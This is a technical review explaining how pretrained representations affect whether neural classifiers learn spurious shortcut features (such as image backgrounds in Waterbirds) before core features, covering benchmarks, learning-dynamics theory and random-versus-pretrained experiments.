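# How pretrained representations change whether shortcuts are learned first

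## Shortcuts, groups and what "learned first" means

A classifier assigns a label to an input, for example by naming the kind of bird in a photograph or marking an online comment as abusive or not. A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples by making small adjustments to its weights that bring its outputs closer to the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the input the label is about. If a second property happens to accompany the label in the training data, the network can use that property instead and still get most of the examples right. Researchers call the property that defines the label the core feature, and the one that merely accompanies it a shortcut or spurious feature. The last two terms are near-synonyms, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, though "spurious" more often refers to an accident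 in how a dataset was assembled and "shortcut" to a feature that a model picks up easily.

Networks that start from random weights often learn the shortcut before the core feature, and several methods for improving accuracy where the shortcut misleads depend on that order. But many networks used in practice start from weights pretrained on a large, general collection of images or text. Such a network may be able to tell birds or backgrounds apart before it trains on the new task, so it is not obvious that it still learns the shortcut first. Testing this requires defining some terms.

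### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, and "landbird" for everything else. The bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land.

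A group consists of the examples that share both a label and a shortcut value, which gives Waterbirds four. In the majority groups the background agrees with the bird; in the minority groups it does not. Correlation strength, written λ, is the share of training examples on which shortcut and label agree, here 4,555 of 4,795, or 95 percent. (Some papers use λ for the opposite share, and their formulas need converting.)

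Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. With groups this unequal, a rule that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of the training images but wrong on every minority image. Average accuracy would hide that failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any group. The table compares the background-only rule with a network that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained with ERM for *Just Train Twice*. The group sizes come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025).

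| Group | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy, background-only rule | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 2,225 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 2,225 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 642 | 0% | 72.6% |

Standard training does much better than the background rule, but the shortcut still makes the network misclassify about a quarter of the minority images. That share depends on when training stops and how the researchers choose their settings. Liu and colleagues chose settings that gave good worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) with ordinary settings and got 97.3 percent accuracy on average and 60.0 percent on the worst group. By then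 their network had fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on those 56 did not carry over to new waterbirds on land.

Three other benchmarks recur in this literature. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the shortcut. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The shortcut is one-sided, so a single λ describes CelebA badly. By Hill and colleagues' counts, 98 percent of the men are not blond, but only 24 percent of the women are blond, so the rule "women are blond, men are not" would be right on just 55 percent of the training set.

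CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. The shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. The smallest contains 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. Liu and colleagues instead report accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, so worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

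Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the second sentence. In the training set, 76 percent of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups holds 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

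### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen features

Most of a network's layers turn an input x into a list of numbers, called the representation. For each label, the last layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

Pretraining means training a network on a large dataset for another task before using it for the task of interest. Image networks have commonly been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. For text, the language model BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words in books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds a new last layer and continues training on the new labels, so the representation itself can change. Training only the new last layer takes less computation and leaves the representation unchanged. Researchers call a representation used this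 way frozen features.

### Three things that "learned first" can mean

In its simplest sense, "learned first" describes a network's predictions. A network has learned the background first if, early in training, its predictions follow the background when the bird and background conflict. "Learning order" is used in this sense and refers to which feature first governs the predictions during training.

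A second meaning of "learned first" is that a feature becomes decodable from the representation first. A feature is decodable if a linear classifier, fitted on data with equally large groups, can read it from the representation, whether or not the network's own last layer uses it. A feature can be decodable before the network has learned anything. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted such classifiers to networks with random weights and could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one of them. They also tested pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. Accuracy on an untrained network was above 60 percent for both letters, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. Asking which feature became decodable first may therefore be uninformative, since both can be decodable at step zero, and this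 is even more likely with pretrained weights.

"Learned first" can also mean that few examples suffice. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, work with artificial features called parities. The input is a string of n entries, each +1 or −1, and a parity of degree s is the product of s of those entries. Building on earlier work, they state that a two-layer network can learn a parity shortcut from on the order of n^O(s)/λ examples, provided the core feature is a parity of much higher degree. This number grows very fast with s, so a low-degree shortcut needs far fewer examples than a high-degree core feature. Most of their experiments draw fresh examples at every training step, so needing few examples is nearly the same as being learned quickly. The two differ on a fixed dataset, where a network can reuse examples. A network can go through the 4,795 Waterbirds images hundreds of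 times, but only the 240 minority images contain any evidence that the bird, not the background, determines the label. A random sample of 100 training images would include about five minority images, one of them a waterbird on land.

### Measuring use and decodability

Two measurements from Qiu and colleagues put predictions and representation on the same scale. Let c(x) be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let s(x) be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let h(x) be the network's score, positive when it predicts "waterbird". Then, on data in which all groups are equally large:

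- core correlation, C = average of c(x) · sign h(x)
- shortcut correlation, S = average of s(x) · sign h(x)

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions always match the feature, and 0 means that they match it no more often than a coin toss would. The groups must be balanced because features that occur together can inflate the correlation. On the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background has a correlation of 0.9 with the bird because bird and background usually occur together, but on balanced data the same rule has a correlation of 0. Qiu and colleagues equate the core correlation with the mean accuracy over the groups, but it is twice that accuracy minus one, so the correlation of 0.95 they use to mark when the core feature is learned corresponds to 97.5 percent accuracy.

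A little algebra connects these numbers to the groups. If a is the average accuracy on the two majority groups and b the average accuracy on the two minority groups, then

C = a + b − 1 and S = a − b.

The two correlations add up to 2a − 1, which cannot exceed 1. Once the network is nearly perfect on the majority groups, the sum is close to 1, so a rise in one correlation means a fall in the other. Solving for b gives b = (1 + C − S)/2, so the network gets fewer than half of the minority images right exactly when S is larger than C. Learning order can therefore be read from a training curve. For the finished network in the table, C is about 0.71 and S is about 0.25, so its predictions follow the bird more than the background, though they still follow the background to a considerable degree.

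Qiu and colleagues measure the decoded correlations by keeping the representation, discarding the last layer and fitting a new one by logistic regression on group-balanced data, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. They then compute the same averages with each refitted layer. Each feature gets its own last layer, so the features don't compete and both decoded correlations can be 1 at the same time.

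A toy case shows how far use and decodability can diverge. Suppose that the representation of an image is frozen and consists of just two numbers, 2s(x) and c(x). The background is there, on a doubled scale, and so is the bird. Both decoded correlations are 1 from the start. Now train the last layer on data with λ = 0.95, from weights of zero. The first step of gradient descent on the logistic loss (the usual loss for two labels) moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its number with the label. For the bird that average is 1. For the background it is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The score after the step is therefore proportional to

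1.8 × 2s(x) + 1 × c(x) = 3.6 s(x) + c(x),

and its sign is always the sign of s(x). A waterbird on land gets −3.6 + 1 = −2.6, hence "landbird". The classifier is right on 95 percent of the training images and on none of the minority images, with S = 1 and C = 0, although a perfect reading of the bird was available to it all along. Further training does correct the minority images in the end, since the bird alone separates the two labels.

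If the representation is s(x) and c(x) on equal scales, the first step gives 0.9 s(x) + c(x), and a waterbird on land gets +0.1, the right answer. Decodability is the same in the two cases, but the learning order is reversed. Any change of starting weights that stretches or shrinks one feature in the representation could have this effect.

The two cases differ in what Hermann and colleagues call availability, which is how easily training can use a feature. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how well the feature predicts the label. Scaling a feature up is one way they raise its availability. In their experiments, linear models end up with little bias towards the more available feature, while nonlinear models keep that bias; the toy case concerns only the first steps of training. They also trained an 18-layer image network on Waterbirds pictures. As the background became more predictive,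 the network's accuracy on conflicting images fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird. Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when measured than when defined, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label.

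Real networks can behave like the toy case. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks from scratch on two-part images. The top part was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom part was a harder picture, which served as the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent. The bottom picture could still be decoded from the networks' features with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck.

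In other cases, the core feature is missing from the representation. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network an easy feature that matched the label 80 percent of the time and a hard one that matched it 90 percent, and the network used the easy one. Across their runs, they could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was also using it.

### What two families of methods need

Error-based group inference finds likely minority examples when nobody has labelled the groups. It trains a first model, the identification model, and treats the training examples which that model misclassifies (the error set) as likely minority examples. A second model then gives those examples extra weight. Just Train Twice is the best-known version. The method works only if training of the first model stops while it follows the shortcut, so that it gets the majority right but fails on minority examples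 (in the notation above, while S is well above C). This stage is temporary. On Waterbirds, the network of Sagawa and colleagues was right on 7.1 percent of its worst training group after one epoch and on all of it after 300, when an error set would have been empty. Some early errors may also come from class imbalance rather than the background, since waterbirds make up only 23 percent of the training set and a network that leans towards "landbird" will miss many of them on any background. These methods also assume that training separates cleanly into a shortcut phase and a core phase, which Qiu and colleagues argue does not hold in general.

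Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's representation fixed and fits a new last layer on held-out data, which in Deep Feature Reweighting contains equally many examples of each group. It requires that the core feature be decodable from the representation. The order in which the features came to govern the predictions does not directly matter, and a network with C = 0 is a good starting point if the bird is still decodable. Whether it will be is mostly an empirical question, since Hill and colleagues point out that there is still no substantial theoretical justification for assuming that standard training learns both features. The best-known evidence on Waterbirds is also hard to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of the dataset with no minority images. It reached 38.4 percent worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 94 percent on birds against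 a plain grey background, so it could evidently recognise the birds. But it had started from ImageNet weights, and the experiment does not separate what it learned about birds during training on Waterbirds from what it had already learned in pretraining.

The same difficulty affects the standard benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues do the same and also use BERT for CivilComments, and Kirichenko and colleagues describe pretrained weights as the common practice on Waterbirds. The 7.1 percent after one epoch therefore comes from a network that could already sort photographs into a thousand categories, dozens of them birds. By contrast, the experiments that trace learning order most closely, such as those of Qiu and colleagues with two-layer networks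 and strings of +1 and −1, start from random weights. If pretraining makes the bird as available as the background, the period that error-based group inference relies on may shrink or disappear, and last-layer retraining becomes easier. If pretraining favours the background, that period may last longer, and it becomes less certain that the bird can be decoded from the network's features.

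## Theory: what sets the learning order, and how the starting point enters

Whether pretraining can stop a network from learning the background first depends on why the network does so. Several mathematical studies of small networks that start from random weights find that the network learns the shortcut first when the shortcut is simpler to compute than the core feature or affects the output more strongly. A high correlation with the label then keeps the shortcut ahead for longer. Pretraining can change how simple a feature is to compute and how strongly it affects the output, but not the correlation, which is a property of the new training data.

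### Why a simpler shortcut gets the larger first push

In one model that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the core feature is a parity of degree c that always equals the label. The shortcut is a parity of degree s over other entries, and the remaining entries are irrelevant. The degrees c and s measure how difficult each feature is to learn. A rule that uses only nine of the ten entries in a degree-ten parity does no better than chance, so a network gains nothing from a partial solution.

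Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Early on, the features with the largest gradients therefore grow fastest. The network here has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive (the neuron is "on"); otherwise it outputs zero. At the start the network's output is close to zero on every input, so all examples pull on the weights equally hard. The pull on a neuron's weight for entry xᵢ is proportional to the average of

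y · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off),

where y is the label. If the neuron's starting weights all have the same size, it is on whenever a majority vote among the entries, some of them with reversed sign, comes out positive.

Suppose first that there is no shortcut. If xᵢ is a core entry, it cancels out of y · xᵢ because xᵢ · xᵢ = 1, leaving a parity of degree c − 1. If xᵢ is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a parity of degree c + 1. The pull therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with parities of those two degrees. Qiu and colleagues write ξ(k) for the correlation with a parity of degree k. Its size shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the length of the string, so the vote correlates much more strongly with low-degree parities.

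When there is a shortcut, the label also correlates with the shortcut parity, and the average of their product is 2λ − 1. For some of the neurons present at the start, the relevant weights then have the following advantage over the irrelevant ones, up to sign:

- core entries: ½ · (ξ(c−1) − ξ(c+1))
- shortcut entries: (λ − ½) · (ξ(s−1) − ξ(s+1))

The imperfect correlation costs the shortcut very little. At λ = 0.95 its first factor is 0.45, against 0.5 for the core feature. The difference in degree matters far more, since the shortcut's advantage divided by the core feature's is about

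(2λ − 1) · n^((c−s)/2).

With strings of 100 entries, a shortcut of degree 2 and a core feature of degree 4, the ratio is about 90. If the two features have the same degree, the ratio is 2λ − 1, which is below 1, so the core feature gets the larger push. In this model, a shortcut thus gets the larger push only if it is less complex than the core feature, by a margin that depends on λ.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains a threshold in their simulations. As λ rose, the time their networks needed to learn the core feature hardly changed up to some point, then increased sharply.

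### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

If a classifier may use only the shortcut, the score that minimizes the logistic loss is

log(λ/(1−λ)) · s(x),

where s(x) is the value of the shortcut, as before. At λ = 0.95 the size of this score is 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for the label that usually accompanies that background.

With the logistic loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At the shortcut-only optimum that probability is 1 − λ for majority examples and λ for minority examples. The average pull towards the core feature is therefore

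λ(1−λ) + (1−λ)λ = 2λ(1−λ).

Without a shortcut, every example would start with a probability of ½ for the wrong label, and the average pull would be ½. The learned shortcut has multiplied the gradient of the core feature by

4λ(1−λ).

This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, 0.19 at λ = 0.95 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. The two terms in the sum are equal, so minority examples supply half of what remains. On a dataset with the proportions of Waterbirds, the 240 minority images would contribute as much as the other 4,555 combined.

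The derivation assumes that the network has already split into a part at the shortcut-only optimum and a remainder whose output is near zero. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training produces this split, though in their simulations most neurons did specialise in one feature or the other. The factor also describes only a slowdown. With fresh examples at every step, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. On limited datasets, slower learning coincided with worse final performance.

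The slowdown eases as the network learns the core feature. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for the slowdown in terms of γ, the size of the core feature's contribution to the score. For large γ, the slowdown approaches 2√(λ(1−λ)), or 0.44 at λ = 0.95. They also write that the best contribution from the shortcut tends to zero as γ grows without limit. But minimizing their loss formula at large finite γ gives ½ log(λ/(1−λ)), which is half the original value, or 1.47 at λ = 0.95. On this calculation, the shortcut still adds to the score long after the core feature starts to govern the predictions.

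The same arithmetic applies with the features' roles exchanged. If a network already uses the core feature well enough to give every correct label a probability of 0.95, each example contributes to the gradient with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The gradient towards the shortcut is then a tenth of what it would be at a score of zero. Pretraining doesn't provide this protection directly, because fine-tuning begins with a new last layer whose initial scores don't usefully track bird or background, however well the representation encodes them. The protection therefore depends on which feature the new layer learns first.

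### Core features with easy parts

Parities are an extreme case because they offer no partial solutions. Qiu and colleagues also study staircase functions, which do. A staircase of degree 3 is the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

and the feature is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Going through the eight possible inputs shows that x₁ alone agrees with the feature on six of them. A network can thus reach 75 percent accuracy by reading one entry, then improve by learning x₁x₂, and so on up. The computation needed to learn a staircase grows polynomially with its degree, whereas for a parity it grows exponentially.

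If the core feature and the shortcut are both staircases, each has a first step that the network can learn immediately, even when the core feature has twice as many steps, so the network learns parts of both at the same time. The correlation strength and the relative complexity of the features determine how much of each it has learned at a given moment, but there need not be a period when it has learned the shortcut and none of the core feature. This is why they object to error-based group inference.

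Qiu and colleagues consider staircases arguably more representative of real data than parities, because real features are also hierarchical and the loss curves for staircases look more like those for real data. The argument rests on resemblance, but it is plausible for birds, since colour or body shape would separate many waterbirds from many landbirds before a network could recognise any species. A pretrained network may already compute several of the higher steps, which would make the core feature easier to learn than its degree suggests, but the staircase experiments do not test this.

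### A proof that follows the whole of training

The parity analysis calculates gradients at chosen moments and assumes what the network has learned in between. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows training from a random start without such assumptions, for one simple pair of features. Each input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two entries, written −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ. The shortcut is the third entry, and the other d − 3 are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch at every step.

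LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the minority share. Here λ is still the majority share, so their λ is written as 1 − λ.

Each hidden neuron starts with small random input weights and an output weight that is positive or negative at random. Training then goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** In some neurons the weight on the shortcut has the opposite sign from the output weight, so the neuron initially works against the shortcut. The label correlates directly with x₃, which gives this weight a steady push proportional to λ − ½, the same factor as in the parity model. The signs soon agree in every neuron.
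2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on the shortcut now grow exponentially. The weights in the XOR direction can grow at a comparable percentage rate, but the steady push they receive is smaller by a factor of about √d, because neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own. By the end of this phase the network's predictions follow x₃ on almost every input.
3. **Suppression.** The network now gets majority examples right by a wide margin, so they contribute little to the gradient and the shortcut's growth slows. The same wide margins also weaken the gradient for XOR, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. This phase takes up most of training.

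In the second phase, the core feature lags behind the shortcut, but the shortcut does not suppress it until later. At the end of the period the theorem covers, accuracy tends to 100 percent on the majority group and to zero on the minority group as d grows. An earlier proof showed that, without the shortcut, a network of this kind would learn XOR from roughly the same number of examples.

The result requires an almost perfect correlation. The minority share must shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so the theorem does not cover a fixed share such as the 5 percent in Waterbirds. Only the third phase needs this condition, and the proof that the shortcut dominates the predictions early in training also holds for a fixed minority share.

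For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. The shortcut's growth is at equilibrium at log(λ/(1−λ)), the shortcut-only optimum from the parity model. Once the network overshoots this point, the weights on the shortcut shrink and the suppression weakens. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, several neurons learned the XOR direction around step 500 and accuracy on the minority group recovered, though other neurons kept the shortcut.

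The simplified calculation follows a single neuron that has already reached the resting point, and it shows how long the XOR weights need to catch up. With g = log(λ/(1−λ)) and w₀ for the starting size of the XOR weights, the time is

log(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1−λ)g),

measured in training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Here the starting weights enter explicitly. At λ = 0.95, a start of w₀ = 0.001 gives a time of about 27, and a start a hundred times larger gives about 10. At λ = 0.99 the smaller start gives about 84. A better starting point therefore shortens the period in which the shortcut dominates, but only logarithmically, and a stronger correlation can easily cancel the gain. The formula cannot show whether a better start would prevent that period altogether, because it assumes that the network has learned the shortcut already.

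### When the order flips

A condition for the order itself comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They use a standard approximation for very wide networks. In such a network, training changes each individual weight so little that a correction on one example alters the output on another by an amount that stays fixed throughout. The function that gives this amount for every pair of examples is the neural tangent kernel. Fazla and Hashemi assume that it has a simple form:

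K(x, x′) = βc · c(x)c(x′) + βs · s(x)s(x′).

Here c(x) and s(x) are again the values of the two features, and βc and βs are their strengths. A large βs means a correction on one bird over water strongly affects the score of every other bird over water. Fazla and Hashemi also assume that separate sets of weights process the two features and that the random starting weights give an average output of zero.

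The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the network is right. With outputs at zero, each training example pushes with weight ½ towards its own label. All the examples push the core part of the output in the right direction, which contributes βc/2 to the growth of every margin. For the shortcut part, a share λ of the examples pushes one way and a share 1 − λ pushes the other, which leaves βs(2λ−1)/2. This helps majority examples and hurts minority ones. (The paper writes α for the majority share.) The expected margins therefore start to grow at these rates:

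- majority examples: (βc + βs(2λ−1)) / 2
- minority examples: (βc − βs(2λ−1)) / 2

Minority margins fall at first if βs(2λ−1) is larger than βc, and rise if it is smaller. The table gives the results for λ = 0.95 and βs = 2.

| Core strength βc | Initial growth, majority margin | Initial growth, minority margin | Minority examples early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | Misclassified, with rising loss |
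| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | At the boundary |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Classified correctly, but with higher loss than the majority |

In the first row the network follows the shortcut from the start. In the last row it follows the core feature and no longer misclassifies the minority examples. Their loss is still higher than the majority's because their margins grow more slowly. The difference between the two growth rates is βs(2λ−1), or 1.8 in every row, and does not depend on the core feature. A method that collects misclassified examples would find nothing useful in the last row, but one that ranks examples by loss might still separate the groups.

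Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown constants and do not derive how pretraining changes them, so reading the table's first row as a random network and its last as a pretrained one is only an illustration. Pretraining could also raise βs, since a million training photographs would include many lakes and forests. The learning order depends only on the ratio of the strengths and flips when βc/βs rises above 2λ − 1. If pretraining doubled both strengths, learning would be faster but the order would stay the same. Since 2λ − 1 never exceeds 1, a core feature that is stronger than the shortcut is learned first at any correlation strength. At λ = 0.75, it only needs to be more than half as strong as the shortcut.

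The flip need not happen for all examples at once. In a second version of the model, Fazla and Hashemi give each example its own shortcut strength and core strength. Whether a minority example's loss rises at first then depends on how the two compare, relative to totals over the whole dataset. A large, clear gull in front of a few blurred trees could be classified correctly from the start while a small duck in dense forest is misclassified. If pretraining helped with some birds more than others, the early mistakes would include only a biased subset of the minority group.

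In a linear model, doubling the scale of a feature in the representation quadruples its strength, because the scale counts once when the weight changes and again when the model uses that weight. In the earlier example with the representation 2s(x) and c(x), the strengths are therefore 4 and 1, which is why the first step gave 3.6 s(x) + c(x). Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on artificial data with inputs scaled by βc and βs, and report that it changed behaviour where their condition predicts. By the reasoning above, though, the model's initial growth rates depend on the squares of βc and βs, so the experiment doesn't test the condition exactly as they state it.

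The rates also describe only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi prove that when the shortcut is ahead, the expected loss of minority examples stays above its starting value of log 2 for some initial period, but they do not say how long. For the first row of the table, their approximate formula for the change in the growth rates gives about +0.35 for the minority margin, so the margin's fall begins to slow immediately.

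### Availability and what is decodable before training

Strength in this analysis is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. They asked how much more available a feature must be to outweigh another feature's higher predictivity. In their artificial data, each feature is a number that varies around +μ for one label and −μ for the other, so a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. They multiply each number by an amplification factor a and combine the two features into a vector of 100 entries. When the core feature was 90 percent predictive and the shortcut was 85 percent predictive but amplified 64 times as much, ReLU networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

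Their theory again uses the neural tangent kernel. For a wide two-layer ReLU network, they find that the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a · μ. Predictivities of 90 and 85 percent correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the less predictive shortcut has more influence once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. For a linear network, the output is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification.

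The result depends on several approximations, including a quadratic formula in place of the true ReLU kernel. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The theorem also concerns the function that the kernel method fits, not the course of training.

Hermann and colleagues changed the availability of features in Waterbirds images without changing the labels. Accuracy on images where bird and background conflict rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. They found the same pattern in networks pretrained on ImageNet. Those networks were evidently still sensitive to how prominent the background was, but this does not show which feature they learned first.

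Another finding ties feature use more directly to the starting weights. Hermann and colleagues summarise earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen as showing that networks trained on two equally predictive image features mainly came to represent one of them, typically the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the network before training. If this holds generally, changing the starting weights should change which feature the network mainly represents, and pretraining a network to recognise objects should give it an advantage with birds.

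However, the finding may not hold for pretrained networks, because a linear classifier may be able to identify both the bird and the background almost perfectly from their representations.

### What the proofs leave out

None of these proofs starts from a pretrained network. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw each neuron's starting weights uniformly from a small sphere, and the gradient calculation for parities assumes neurons that initially favour no feature. Fazla and Hashemi need starting weights symmetric around zero. Pretrained weights satisfy none of these conditions, because they encode features that were useful on other data.

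The assumption that separate weights process the two features is also harder to defend after pretraining. A layer that has learned to recognise gulls may also respond to the sea, because the two often appeared together in the training photographs. In principle, one could compute a pretrained network's kernel, measure how strongly it responds to birds and to backgrounds, and use those measurements in place of βc and βs, but none of these papers does so.

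Fazla and Hashemi's theory is for networks that start from random weights, but they started all the networks in their experiments from ImageNet weights. To motivate their analysis, they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average scores for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The background scores settled much faster than the bird scores, as the theory predicts when the shortcut is stronger. If the same condition holds for pretrained networks, ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the bird feature enough to reverse the learning order on this dataset. Without a matching run from random weights, the experiment cannot show whether pretraining narrowed the gap between the two, widened it or left it unchanged.

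## Experiments that compare random and pretrained starting weights

Qiu and colleagues trained the same network on the same images, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights, and tracked how much it used the core feature and the shortcut during training. When the network started from ImageNet weights, a linear classifier could read the core feature from it almost from the beginning of training, and the network's predictions never followed the shortcut closely. With random starting weights, the predictions followed the shortcut more closely, and on Waterbirds the network did not learn the bird feature at all. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining reduces reliance on a shortcut, but weaker evidence about which feature the network uses first.

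### Design and measurements

Qiu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a new last layer and two datasets, Waterbirds and Domino images. The Domino images are two-part pictures like those in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. One half shows a truck or a car, the core feature, and the other half shows the shortcut. There were three shortcuts of increasing difficulty: a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, and a dress or a coat. Qiu and colleagues compared the three at λ = 0.95 and also varied λ.

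At the end of every epoch, they measured the core and shortcut correlations, C and S, and the two decoded correlations. Each epoch covered only part of the data, so they took measurements more often than once per full pass. The update counts in the table are based on batch sizes of 64 and 32.

| | Domino images | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per epoch | 5,000 | 500 |
| Weight updates between measurements | about 78 | about 16 |
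| Minority images between measurements, at λ = 0.95 | about 250 | about 25 |
| Correction for unequal classes | none needed | errors on the rarer class count for more |

To measure decodability, they fitted a logistic regression to at most 2,000 group-balanced validation images and tested it on the same number of other images. Waterbirds has only 1,199 validation images, so they could fit the regression to at most 600, although a ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers. With so few examples, the decoded correlations on Waterbirds probably understate what the representation contains.

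### Domino images

When the network started from random weights, a harder shortcut did less damage to its final performance on trucks and cars, as with the staircase functions. The choice of shortcut made little difference when the network started from ImageNet weights. Qiu and colleagues were surprised that raising λ also had little effect in this case, and the shortcut correlation stayed low throughout training.

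Without pretraining, the difficulty of learning a shortcut can greatly affect accuracy. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called LeNet to sort handwritten digits into five classes. In 99.5 percent of the images in each class, the digit appeared with that class's own background colour. Worst-group accuracy was 0 percent when the coloured patch was large, 66 percent when it was medium and 97 percent when it was small. These figures show how widely accuracy can vary, but they don't predict how ResNet-50 would perform, because this task is much easier than telling trucks from cars.

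However, the Domino images may favour pretraining. ImageNet has several categories of truck and car but none of handwritten digits, so ImageNet weights should strengthen the core feature more than a digit shortcut. In the kernel model discussed earlier, the order in which the two features are learned depends on the ratio of their strengths, so this change could reverse it. A tougher test would use a shortcut that the pretraining data also cover.

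Qiu and colleagues built a harder Domino dataset with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the shortcut. At λ = 0.95, standard training reached a core correlation of 0.375, or 69 percent accuracy averaged over the groups. On balanced data, it reached 0.70, or 85 percent. The researchers describe the balanced run as training from scratch, so both results probably come from random starting weights, and they do not show how much ImageNet weights would have helped.

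### Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues report that the network with random starting weights failed entirely to learn the bird, in line with earlier work. Joshi and colleagues measure the gap between random and pretrained starting weights for several training methods. These include group balancing, which fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from every group so that the background no longer predicts the label, and Deep Feature Reweighting, the form of last-layer retraining described earlier. The ranges in the table cover runs with different settings, such as whether training stopped early.

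| Method | Worst group, ImageNet weights | Worst group, random weights | Average, ImageNet weights | Average, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7–80.1% | 10.3–23.5% | 97.3–98.1% | 82.2–89.3% |
| Group balancing | 87.5–88.1% | 50.6–50.8% | 93.4–95.5% | 61.7–64.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 90.6% | 50.8% | 93.4% | 63.8% |

Even with balanced groups, the network with random starting weights did no better than chance on its worst group. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images and the difficulty of telling the birds apart.

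Standard training from random weights still did better than calling every bird a landbird, which would give an average accuracy of 77 percent when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. With one choice of settings, the network reached 88.5 percent on this measure and 12.8 percent on the worst group, both averaged over three runs. Minority images make up only 5 percent of the weight, so it must have been right on at least 88 percent of the majority images. It could not learn to recognize the bird even from balanced batches, so it was presumably using the background.

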